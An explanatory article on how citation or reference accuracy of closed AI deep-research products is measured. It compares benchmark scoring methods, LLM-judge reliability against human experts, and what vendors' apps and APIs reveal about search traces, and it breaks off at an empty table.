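# Reference accuracy in closed AI research systems, and what it can show about grounding

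## What does it mean to check whether an AI research report is grounded?

A research agent is an AI system that plans web searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a report with citations. Vendors call the product "deep research". Xu and Peng (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research*, date Google's version to December 2024, OpenAI's and Perplexity's to February 2025, and Anthropic's to April 2025. These systems are closed, meaning that anyone with an account can use them but outsiders cannot inspect the model, the search index or the intermediate steps.

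Vendors present citations as a reason to trust their systems' reports. OpenAI promised in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that every output would be "fully documented, with clear citations". Outsiders test such promises by opening the cited pages and checking whether each one supports the claim that cites it. The share of citations that pass is the system's reference accuracy, which many papers call citation accuracy. People often treat this number as a measure of grounding, which is how much a report's claims depend on evidence the system retrieved. But a system can score high even when its reports are weakly grounded.

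### From a question to a report with links

OpenAI gave the example of a user planning a translation app for the iPhone. The user asked for iPhone and Android market shares in twenty countries, the share of people in each who want to learn another language, and the growth in mobile phone use over ten years. The user also asked which markets to enter. The agent returned two tables covering all twenty countries and recommended starting with Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

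In OpenAI's product, a run begins with a proposed research plan that the user can change, according to the help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The agent then searches and reads while the user watches its progress or interrupts to redirect it. At launch, this took 5 to 30 minutes. The finished report opens with a table of contents, a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. Google's product searches, finds something of interest and starts a new search based on it, repeating this several times before it writes anything, according to Citron (2024) in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*.

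### The check from outside

Suppose a report on the translation app contains this invented sentence, followed by a link to a survey company's page: "In 2024, 41 percent of Brazilian adults were learning a second language." An evaluator who has only the finished report starts by extracting the claim and its link. Most checks score claim-source pairs, each made up of one statement and one page cited for it, so a sentence with two links yields two pairs. Even extraction requires some judgement, because a link at the end of a paragraph may apply to the last sentence or to all of them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) treat such a link as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the passage.

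Next the evaluator runs a fetcher, a program that downloads the cited page. Suppose the page opens and its text reads: "41 percent of Brazilian adults would like to learn a second language." A person or a language model then compares the claim with the page's text and decides whether the page supports the claim. The larger tests use a language model, called an LLM judge, mainly because it costs less. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) needed about 80,000 such decisions, and hiring human annotators for all of them would have cost too much.

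The number, the country and the subject all match in the Brazilian case, but wanting to learn a language is different from learning one, so a careful judge marks the pair as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues separately score whether the link works, whether the page is about the same subject, and whether it supports the specific facts. The invented sentence would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

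The evaluator repeats this for every pair and counts how many are supported. If the judge finds support in 30 of a report's 40 pairs, the report's reference accuracy is 75 percent. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow much the same steps in *DeepResearch Bench*, a widely used test of research agents. They interpret an agent's result as "reflecting its ability to ground statements with appropriate sources correctly", which is the interpretation at issue here.

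Even taken at face value, the score excludes claims that have no citation. It also does not measure whether the cited page is correct, so a false claim copied accurately from a mistaken page counts as a success. Source quality does not affect the score either. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to the same medical question, one citing a government health agency and the other a personal wellness blog. Both could pass a check of whether the cited source supports the answer.

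### Where the check came from

The method was in use before the products it is now applied to. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four generative search engines, which answer a query with a short text containing links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each, drawn from varied sources, including old Google searches, new Reddit questions and the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. They collected the answers between late February and late March 2023, and 34 human annotators judged them. They excluded ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave in-line citations at the time.

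Liu and his co-authors took the idea of verifiability from Wikipedia, which requires sources to fully support every statement, and split it into two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision, from which reference accuracy derives, is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. On average, recall was only 51.5 percent and precision was 74.5 percent.

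In one of their examples of what the annotators checked, a system was asked about recent discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. It answered that Webb had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and cited a NASA page. The page was real and on topic, but it reported that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, so it did not support the claim about a first image.

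Liu and colleagues also found that answers which people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. They suggested that this was because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, whether or not it answers the question. So even in 2023, a high support score did not show that an answer was good.

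### The chain inside the system

The outside check starts with the finished report. The system takes several steps to produce each citation, and most of them leave little trace in the report.

| Step | What happens | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user types a request and may edit the plan | All of it |
| Search | The system sends queries to a search index and receives results | Sometimes a log entry or a summary |
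| Reading | The system opens some results and passes text from them to the model | Some page addresses, but rarely the text itself |
| Notes | The model works out what to keep and what to look for next | At most a summary |
| Draft | The model writes the report from the material it holds | The finished version |
| Citation | The system attaches page addresses to sentences | The address, but not why the system chose it |

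The missing steps matter because a system can arrive at the same sentence, link and score in different ways. If the survey company's page in the example did state that 41 percent of Brazilian adults were learning a second language in 2024, the pair would pass. The model might have taken the figure from that page. It may instead have taken the figure from a newspaper article and cited the survey company as the more respectable source. Or the figure may have been in the model's training data, and the system then searched for a page that agreed with it.

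Citation support means that the cited page contains evidence for the claim, whether or not the system used it. Citation faithfulness means that the system relied on the cited page when it wrote the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness more strictly: the system must have retrieved the page, the page must support the statement, and the page must have causally affected the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have used the document, or it may have already had the answer and picked a document that agreed. Because the output is the same in both cases, Wallat and colleagues conjecture that anyone judging faithfulness needs to see the process behind the answer as well as the citation.

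Reference accuracy measures whether the cited source supports a claim, while grounding concerns what the claim depended on. A claim can have either without the other. If the Brazilian figure came from the newspaper article, the claim rests on retrieved evidence even though the citation points to the wrong place. In the original version of the example, where the page reported a wish to learn, the system may well have misread the page. In that case the claim depended on the page, but the check still correctly records a failure.

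### What makes the check difficult

Closed systems are hard to evaluate because the evaluator cannot see most of the internal steps, the cited page may not open, and both the system and the web change between tests.

Because the intermediate steps are hidden, evaluators have to judge the whole process by the finished report, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. When a cited page doesn't support its sentence, evaluators can't tell why. The search may have returned a poor page, the model may have misread a good one, or the system may have attached the right page to the wrong sentence. Seo and colleagues note that even the division of labour between the search service and the model "remains opaque". Collecting the material can also take work. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed the question, the answer, the citations and the page addresses, but the vendors' programming interfaces did not supply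 all of these, so they wrote scripts to extract them from the products' websites.

An unreachable page is a cited page that the evaluator's fetcher could not read. The address may be dead or invented, or the page may sit behind a paywall, respond too slowly or block automated visitors. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that about 15 percent of addresses returned an error. Seo and colleagues, who obeyed the rules that websites set for crawlers, retrieved only 58.3 percent of nearly 400,000 distinct addresses. DeepTRACE excludes unreachable pages from the relevant calculations, on the grounds that a user probably could not open them either. That is fair for a deleted page, but much less so for a forum that blocks crawlers and opens normally in a browser. The research agent may also have read the page without trouble, through access that the evaluator lacks.

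Both the research systems and the pages they cite change over time. OpenAI has kept the name "deep research" while changing the product. In April 2025 it introduced a lightweight version that took over once a user had used up the allowance for the full one. It added a visual browser through a separate agent mode in July 2025, and in February 2026 it let users restrict searches to trusted sites. The product now runs on the latest models by default, and users can choose older ones. A score for "deep research" therefore applies to a particular date and configuration. Du and colleagues published their data collection dates for this reason, and could not confirm whether Google's product had changed while they were gathering reports from it. Seo and colleagues sent all their queries within 15 days to keep the web results comparable across models. A supported claim can also become unsupported without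 any change to the system, for example if the survey company replaces its 2024 figures with those for 2025.

### Who relies on the scores

Reference accuracy is useful to both buyers and researchers. OpenAI aimed its product at people in finance, science, policy and engineering who need precise and reliable research, and OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a training page, recommends it for building "an evidence-backed brief". A bank or ministry choosing between such products cannot look inside them, so a published score is one of the few things it can compare. Researchers use the scores to rank systems and find out what goes wrong in them.

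Ordinary readers depend on the scores less directly, because few of them check references themselves. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems and recorded how they used the references. Click rates stayed below 25 percent on every system. ChatGPT had the highest engagement of the nine, with a click rate of about 12 percent. Satisfaction was still high. The sample was small, but larger ones show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary in Google very rarely clicked on its sources.

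Surveys give a somewhat more favorable picture. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, cites an Ipsos study of British users in which 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences has been reported with two different figures for people who always or often click from chatbots to original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives 4 percent of all respondents in 27 markets, while the journalism network GIJN gives 42 percent of chatbot users. These figures are roughly consistent, since about one person in ten gets news from a chatbot in a given week.

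All of this evidence is about chatbots and search pages. Someone who has waited half an hour for a research report may read its sources more carefully, or may be more inclined to accept it, and these studies don't show which. They do give a reason to doubt that user satisfaction could replace an outside check. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with search-equipped models and about 12,000 user votes, found that the number of citations influenced which answer people preferred, even when the cited content did not directly support the claims.

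## How is reference accuracy calculated, and how reliable is the judge?

To turn a set of reports into one percentage, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a claim, which link belongs to it, whether a repeated claim counts again, and how to combine long reports with short ones. These choices differ between tests of research agents, so 70 percent in one test may not mean the same thing as 70 percent in another. The tests also rely on an LLM judge, whose mistakes affect the score.

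### The FACT procedure

The citation test in DeepResearch Bench is called FACT, short for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness. Du and colleagues gave research agents 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, and put each report through four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the report and lists each statement together with the address of the page it cites.
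2. The model looks for statements that cite the same page and give exactly the same fact, and keeps only one of them.
3. Jina Reader, a service that converts web pages to plain text, downloads the cited page.
4. The model decides whether the text gives sufficient evidence for the statement. The verdict is either "support" or "not support", with nothing in between.

The second step matters because research reports repeat claims. A market figure may appear in the summary, the body and the conclusion, with the same link each time. Without the second step, it would be counted three times, whether it was right or wrong.

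For each task *t*, let *U(t)* be the number of unique claim-source pairs and *S(t)* the number that the judge marks as supported. The formulas are:

Accuracy for one task: *Acc(t)* = *S(t)* / *U(t)*, or 0 if *U(t)* = 0

Citation accuracy: the sum of *Acc(t)* over all tasks, divided by the number of tasks

Effective citations: the sum of *S(t)* over all tasks, divided by the number of tasks

Effective citations measure quantity, which is not reflected in an accuracy score. Google's agent averaged 111 effective citations per task at 81 percent accuracy, while Perplexity's averaged 31 at 90 percent.

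### Averaging by task or by citation

Suppose an agent writes reports for two tasks. The first report has two citations, one of them supported, and the second has 100, of which 90 are supported. FACT averages the two accuracy rates, 50 percent and 90 percent, for a score of 70 percent. Pooling all the citations would give 91 supported out of 102, or 89 percent.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The average by task estimates how well supported the citations in a typical report are, and gives a report with two links the same weight as one with 100. The pooled figure is the chance that a citation picked at random from the whole collection is supported, so a few long reports can dominate it. A reader comparing two published scores needs to know which calculation produced each one.

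Giving reports without citations a score of zero can matter even more. If the same agent completes a third task and includes no links, its average by task drops from 70 to 47 percent, while the pooled figure stays at 89 percent. Du and colleagues count such a report as a failure to provide supported information, which is reasonable for a research tool, but the resulting score mixes wrong citations with missing ones. A report also scores zero if the extraction model fails to recognise its links.

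### Citations that a report could have made

FACT checks each statement only against the sources it cites. DeepTRACE's judge compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists, whether or not the statement cites that source. This produces two matrices, each with one row per statement and one column per source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites, and the factual support matrix marks which sources support it.

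Narayanan Venkit and colleagues illustrate the method with an answer that has seven statements and five sources:

| Statement | Cites | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Source 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Sources 1 and 3 | No, neither does |
| 4 | Source 2 | Yes |
| 5 | Source 5 | Yes |
| 6 | Source 4 | No |
| 7 | None | Not applicable |

Citation accuracy is the number of cells marked in both the citation matrix and the support matrix, divided by the number marked in the citation matrix. Here that is 4/7, or 57 percent. Citation thoroughness is the same four cells divided by the ten marked in the support matrix, so the answer made 40 percent of the correct citations available to it.

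DeepTRACE also reports the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. In the example this is one in six, because only statement 3 lacks any support. Statement 6 cites the wrong source, but another source on the list supports it. FACT would record both statements as failures. A reader who checks the whole source list can still verify statement 6, but statement 3 may be wrong.

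Thoroughness is harder to interpret. Statement 1 cites only source 1, but source 4 also supports it, and this lowers the score even though one good source is enough for most purposes. An answer that draws on several pages with the same content will tend to have low thoroughness however carefully it cites them. The method also requires many more decisions from the judge, 35 in the example compared with seven if it looked only at the citations.

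### Claims without links

Much of the text in a research report has no links. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to some of this text. It sorts claims into six types, A to F. Type A claims have their own citation, while types B and C have none but rely on support given elsewhere in the report. Types D to F cover structural sentences, claims that nobody could verify, and claims with no identifiable support. *DEER* checks only types A to C against sources.

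A language model finds sources for an uncited claim by identifying the earlier sentences that the claim depends on and using their citations. In the paper's notation, *C(s)* is the set of pages that sentence *s* cites, and *R(s)* is the set of earlier sentences that *s* depends on. The judge then checks *s* against *V(s)*, which contains the pages in *C(s)* and those cited by any sentence in *R(s)*.

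Suppose the translation-app report cites a survey for the share of Brazilian adults who want to learn a second language. Several sections later it states, without a link, that most Brazilian adults are potential customers. DEER would trace the later claim back to the survey and check it there. If the survey gave the share as 41 percent, the claim would fail. FACT would not check the claim at all. Onweller and colleagues also assign links to uncited sentences, but they match by position within a passage, while DEER matches by meaning and can do so across sections. Either method can pair a claim with a page that has little to do with it.

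*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a research request for each of 100 published survey papers, which the paper would answer. It scores cited and uncited statements in the resulting reports separately. For each cited statement, the judge finds the most relevant passage on the cited page and checks whether the two agree. The match rate is the share of cited statements that agree with their passages. For uncited statements, the evaluator first removes common knowledge. Two Gemini models with web access then give three verdicts each on every remaining statement, and the majority decides whether it counts as true.

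Match rates for the six systems tested ranged from 31 to 79 percent, and factual accuracy for uncited statements ranged from 82 to 99 percent. Uncited statements scored higher in every system, but this doesn't mean that citing a source makes a claim less reliable. A cited statement has to agree with one particular page, while evidence anywhere on the web can confirm an uncited one. The uncited statements may also have been more general and so easier to get right. Because both judges come from the same model family, they probably make some of the same mistakes, which makes their six votes less informative than six independent ones.

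*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) counts errors instead of calculating a share. It groups all the claims that cite the same page, so that the judge needs to open it only once. An invalid link counts as one error. An irrelevant page also counts as one error, and the judge doesn't check the individual claims. If the page is relevant, each claim it fails to support is an error. Ten claims that cite one irrelevant page therefore produce a single error, where FACT would record up to ten failures. Longer reports also tend to collect more errors, even when a smaller share of their citations is wrong.

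### The same report under each method

An invented report can show how much these rules matter. Eight of its 12 factual statements have one citation each. The cited page supports six of the eight, but two of those six repeat a fact that the report has already given with the same link. One of the two failed citations is for a claim that another listed page supports. The other four statements have no link. Two build on earlier cited statements but aren't supported by the pages cited there, and the other two have no identifiable source. A web search would confirm all four. The support matrix has 12 marks in total, and every page opens and is on topic.

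| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: citation accuracy | 4 of 6 unique pairs | 67% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues: citation accuracy | 6 of 8 citations | 75% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues: citation thoroughness | 6 of 12 possible citations | 50% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues: unsupported statements | 5 of 12 statements | 42% |
| Han and colleagues: claims supported, including traced claims | 6 of 10 claims | 60% |
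| Li and colleagues: match rate for cited statements | 6 of 8 statements | 75% |
| Li and colleagues: accuracy of uncited statements | 4 of 4 statements | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues: citation errors | 2 unsupported claims | 2 errors |

The judge makes no mistakes in this example, and the pages and verdicts stay the same throughout. But the share supported by the report's own sources ranges from 58 percent when DeepTRACE counts all 12 statements to 75 percent when a method counts only the eight citations. The two uncited statements that build on earlier ones fail in DEER, which looks for support in the report's own sources, but pass in ReportBench, which looks for it anywhere.

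### Working links and unsupported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified*, which came out in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models on 130 research questions and scored working links, relevance and factual support separately. Each model worked inside a research agent that the evaluators had set up, with instructions on how to format citations, so the results describe the models and not the vendors' deep research products. A selection shows the pattern:

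| Model | Questions with valid citations | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
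| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were relevant. Factual support ranged from 39 to 77 percent. GPT-5.4 came second of all 14 models on relevance and tenth on factual support. Someone who clicked its links and skimmed the pages would have found little wrong, although fewer than half of its citations passed the factual check.

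Some of the gap may come from the scoring rules. The factual check fails a claim if the judge is uncertain. A link also covers the uncited sentences before it, so a three-sentence passage ending in one link yields three checks. If the page supports only the last sentence, the passage scores one out of three, but it would get full marks if the link applied to that sentence alone. The relevance judge is given only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If the factual check used the same shortened text, it would fail any claim whose evidence came later in the page.

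The treatment of missing citations can change which model scores higher. Pixtral Large scored higher than GPT-5.4 on factual support, but it produced valid citations for only one question in six. If questions without valid citations counted as zero, as they do in FACT, its score would fall from 51 percent to about 9 percent, while GPT-5.4 would stay at about 48 percent.

### How often the judge agrees with people

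Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often its decisions matched their own. Other evaluators do report agreement rates, which vary widely.

Du and colleagues compared the FACT judge with human verdicts on 100 randomly chosen pairs. The judge accepted 96 percent of the pairs that people considered supported and rejected 92 percent of those they considered unsupported. If these rates hold in general, judge error changes the score only slightly. An agent with a true accuracy of 90 percent would score 87 percent, and one at 50 percent would score 52 percent.

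The sample is small, though. If 25 of the 100 pairs were unsupported, a rate of 92 percent means 23 correct rejections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 74 to 99 percent. If the rate were really 74 percent, the agent with a true accuracy of 50 percent would score 61. The preprint also describes a much larger human study, but its more than 70 annotators rated the quality of reports, not the citations. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Du and colleagues describe their evaluation methods as "highly aligned with expert judges", but for citations, the evidence in the preprint is the check on 100 pairs.

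Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran a check of the same size on DeepTRACE and found a correlation of 0.62 between the judge and human annotators, which they call moderate. For yes-or-no verdicts, that corresponds to about 81 percent agreement if both answers are equally common and the judge errs equally often in each direction. The rates that Du and colleagues report would give a correlation of nearly 0.9. DeepTRACE used GPT-5 as the judge, a more capable model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a better model doesn't guarantee better agreement. The two checks also differed in the judge's instructions, the mix of claims and the annotators.

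The evaluator can also make mistakes before the judge reads any page. Han and colleagues measured each stage of DEER with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. Checking claims against sources scored 92 at best, and 83 in a cheaper version with a retrieval step. Sorting claims into types A to F scored only 65 to 69. The types determine which claims DEER checks, so sorting mistakes change the denominator of DEER's score.

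*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with ScholarQA-CS2, a test of research systems on computer science questions. Experts chose five to eight central claims from each report and assessed their citations, while the judge made its own selection. When the researchers used the scores to compare reports, the experts and the judge agreed in only 50 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the measure and the experts' familiarity with the topic. When both assessed the same claims, agreement rose to 69 percent on whether a claim's citations fully supported it and 75 percent on whether an individual citation supported its claim. Where they still disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient than the experts, which suggests that automated scores tend to be too high.

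Reports from Elicit, a research tool for scientific literature, caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. Leaving them out raised the two agreement rates to 75 and 81 percent. Leniency would do little harm to rankings if it raised every system's score equally, but a judge that is less reliable on one system's reports can rank that system wrongly, even if the judge's average error looks acceptable.

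The judge is less reliable when asked for a broader opinion. In early trials, Wang and colleagues asked language models to rate reports on a scale such as 0 to 10, and agreement with people stayed below 60 percent. Once a model judged a report to be good overall, it rarely checked for individual errors. When the researchers asked two models to flag factual claims that lacked proper citations, agreement reached 86 percent. This supports the usual practice of breaking the check into small decisions, even though extraction introduces errors.

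### How often the people are right

All these comparisons assume that the human verdict is correct. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by hiding claims with known answers among those given to specialists to check. The specialists had doctoral-level expertise and at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the relevant field. Each proposed six research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident judging.

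About a quarter of the claims had known answers. To make the false ones, the evaluators altered real sentences from the reports, copying mistakes they had seen research agents make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. For the true ones, they chose narrow claims whose cited source clearly supported them. The specialists knew the material contained hidden tests, and they had to pass them to receive full pay.

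The specialists, working alone, were right on 60.8 percent of the known-answer claims. The final test set has 143 such claims, and 120 of them contain planted errors, so a person who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84 percent. The specialists were too trusting. They must have accepted at least 33 planted errors, even if they also misjudged all 23 true claims.

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks the same claims and, where it disagrees with the current label, submits its own verdict with evidence. The specialist compares the two rationales and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger. The next round starts from the revised labels and uses a more capable agent. Accuracy rose to 80.4 percent after the first round, 85.3 after the second and 90.9 after the third.

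In the first round, the specialist was wrong and accepted a correction from the agent on 22 percent of the claims. The specialist was right and rejected a mistaken challenge on 13 percent, and gave up a correct answer because of the agent's challenge on only 3 percent. Some of the improvement may come from time and familiarity, since the specialists returned to the same reports in every round.

The 60.8 percent figure doesn't apply directly to reference accuracy, because the specialists had to decide whether a claim was true in light of the wider scientific literature, which is much harder than deciding whether one page supports it. It is still a reason to be careful about using human verdicts as the standard, particularly for technical claims. When a judge and a person disagree, the person may have missed something. Expertise can also change the standard people apply. Hwang and colleagues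 found that agreement with the judge on whether claims had full support fell from 63 to 53 percent when experts assessed answers to questions they had written themselves, and suggest that people who know a literature well expect more support for a claim.

Huang and colleagues used the audited labels to test automated fact-checkers on 621 claims. Checkers that rely mainly on short search extracts were right 53 to 59 percent of the time, and general research agents 68 to 69 percent. The team's own DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87 percent with GPT-5. It had an advantage because versions of it had proposed many of the label corrections. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a benchmark to the agents involved, and they plan further expert reviews to correct for this.

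Checking claims against the wider literature also costs far more than checking them against cited pages. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per claim, or about $116 for a report with 100 claims. The most accurate version of DEER's source check costs $3.46 per thousand claims, or about 35 cents for the same report.

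## What do closed research systems reveal about their citations, and what do they withhold?

To find out how a link got into a report, an outsider needs some record of the run, including what the system searched for, which pages it opened and what text it read. Citation opacity is the lack of this information. It varies between vendors, and between a vendor's consumer product and its programming interface (API), which developers use to build its models into their own software.

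### OpenAI's app and its programming interface

Developers who use OpenAI's API get a more detailed record than people who use ChatGPT. The table compares OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT with its developer guide, *Web search*. The guide's examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, which dates it to late 2026.

| Information | Deep research report in ChatGPT | Web search through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the cited page | Yes | Yes, with the page's title |
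| Position of the citation | A link in the report | Character positions in the answer |
| Quoted passage from the source | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Pages consulted | A list of sources used | Every address consulted, on request |
| Search queries | An activity history | Usually |
| Page text that the model read | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

For OpenAI's reasoning models, the API logs each search, each page the model opened and each search within a page. OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* describes this kind of record as exposing "all intermediate steps". But the entry for an opened page records only that the model opened it, and neither guide describes a field containing the text the model received.

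Developers can influence how much text the model reads, but they don't see that text. One setting makes a low, medium or high amount of search-result text available to the model, and another lifts the cap on how much text a long run can collect. A third restricts the tool to cached or indexed copies of pages, so an evaluator who opens a cited page may see a newer version than the model did.

The full list of addresses is often longer than the list of citations. It also includes live feeds for sport, weather and finance, under labels such as "oai-finance". An outsider may have no public page to check a claim from one of these feeds against. An older OpenAI interface, Chat Completions, doesn't supply the full list.

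The API's fuller record may not describe what happens in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's deep research guide, which mentions GPT-5.6 and so dates from mid-2026 or later, ChatGPT first uses a separate model to clarify the request and rewrite it as a more detailed prompt. The API skips both steps unless the developer adds them. The same question can therefore reach the research model as different instructions in ChatGPT and the API.

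Other companies' apps also behave differently from their APIs. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared records from four consumer apps with the behaviour of the same companies' models through their APIs. In the apps, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several search queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time. Through the APIs, only OpenAI's model still sent several at once. The prompts and model versions differed between the apps and the APIs, so the interface may not explain all of the difference.

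The app records came from 613 users who donated their data through a procedure that complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They cover about 48,700 exchanges in which the app searched the web, and include the queries, search results and cited addresses. Users of these apps can therefore obtain much of the record of a search if they ask for it. Amani and colleagues found that some claims in the answers matched search results that the answer didn't cite, which a reader could not have discovered from the citations. The exchanges were ordinary conversations, though, not long research reports.

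### CiteTrace and its five citation formats

Seo and colleagues had to handle five vendors' formats when they built CiteTrace, the dataset behind *Verified Misguidance* (May 2026). They took their questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming. They chose communities where good answers require expertise, companies have an interest in what people believe, and the questions bear on real decisions. They drew 400 questions from each community, all posted since 2018 and with a score of at least five. Sampling in proportion to size would have produced mostly programming questions, because Stack Overflow held 82 percent of the eligible pool.

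The CiteTrace researchers put all 11,200 questions to ten models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, between 26 March and 9 April 2026. Each model received the question's title and a short instruction to search and answer accurately, with nothing about how to cite. The 112,000 responses contained 1,271,046 claim-source pairs, or about 11 per response. The researchers used search-equipped models through APIs, so CiteTrace is better evidence about how vendors deliver citations than about deep research reports.

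A language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each page's purpose suited the question, whether that type of source was credible for the subject, and whether the page supported the cited text. The third criterion, which the paper calls fidelity, is the closest to reference accuracy. Its five grades are supported, amplified, contradicted, misattributed and fabricated. Only misattributed and fabricated citations count as failures, so a citation passes even if its page contradicts the claim, though this was rare.

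"Fabricated" can also include a figure correctly calculated from the cited source. In one example, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page estimated 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives 99.4 percent. The pair was graded as fabricated because the model had calculated the figure itself and attributed it to the agency.

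Before any of this judging, Seo and colleagues had to convert the five citation formats into pairs of text and address:

| Provider, March–April 2026 | What the API returned | Text that CiteTrace scored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Character positions and an address | The two sentences before the marker |
| xAI | Character positions and an address | The two sentences before the marker |
| Perplexity | A numbered marker and a separate list of addresses | The two sentences before the marker |
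| Anthropic | A block of text and an address | The last two sentences of the block |
| Google | A block of text and an address, sometimes a proxy | The last two sentences of the block |

A citation marker doesn't show where the claim it supports begins. Seo and colleagues reasoned that a window of two sentences would include the claim, even if it also took in other text. But the extra text can make a good citation fail. Suppose the translation-app report contains these invented sentences: "Brazil has about 160 million adults. In 2024, 41 percent of them wanted to learn a second language." A link to the survey follows the second sentence. If the judge treats the population figure as the main claim, the citation fails, although the survey supports the sentence that cites it. The window can also be too short if a claim spans three sentences.

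One of the paper's examples shows how the window affects the check. Perplexity's Sonar cited a probiotics seller's page after two sentences, the first about contaminated drinking water and the second about swimming pools. Seo and colleagues searched the page for six terms, three from each sentence, and found none of them. The citation would have failed even if they had checked only the second sentence. If the page had supported that sentence but not the first, the verdict would have depended on whether the evaluator treated the first sentence as part of the claim.

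Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds, mainly because their crawler could not download many of the more doubtful sources. However, a window that takes in unrelated text raises the fidelity failure rate, and only for the three companies whose APIs returned markers.

For OpenAI, the guess may have been unnecessary. OpenAI describes the start and end positions as marking the text that the citation refers to. An evaluator can use that span directly if it covers the whole claim, but still has to guess if it covers only the link. CiteTrace used the positions only to locate the marker.

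Blocks of text remove the guesswork about length, but an evaluator who misunderstands what a block contains can make a more serious error. Seo and colleagues treated Anthropic's blocks as part of the model's answer. In one of their examples, the text they scored for Claude Haiku 4.5 warns of "dizziness, fatigue or feeling faint (a recipe for injury)" after giving blood. The same words appear on the cited page, a fitness company's blog. Claude may have copied them into its answer, but the field is named "cited_text", so it may instead hold a passage that the API quotes from the source.

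If so, the judge was comparing the page with itself, and Anthropic's citations would score well whatever Claude had written. Anthropic's two models did have the lowest fidelity failure rates of the ten, at 12 to 13 percent. The released data include the original responses, so anyone could test this explanation by checking whether the scored text appears in them. A quoted passage would show readers which part of the page the system was pointing to, but it can't substitute for the claim.

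Some of the links from Google's Gemini models ran through proxy addresses that redirect to the real page. The evaluator has to follow the redirect to find out what the model cited, and CiteTrace allowed ten seconds for this. If a redirect fails, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the page is missing or only the redirect is broken. Failed redirects could contribute to the high share of Google's links that never opened.

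### Levels of disclosure

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, describe an agent's run in a notation that helps to compare what vendors disclose:

*H* = {*q*, (*τ*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀), (*τ*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*τ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)}

Here *q* is the question. Each step consists of some reasoning *τ*, an action *a*, such as searching or opening a page, and an observation *o*, the result of that action. The last action is the answer, so a reader who has only the report sees *q* and the last *a*. The observations matter most for judging citations, because they contain the text the system had available when it wrote.

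| System | Reasoning | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
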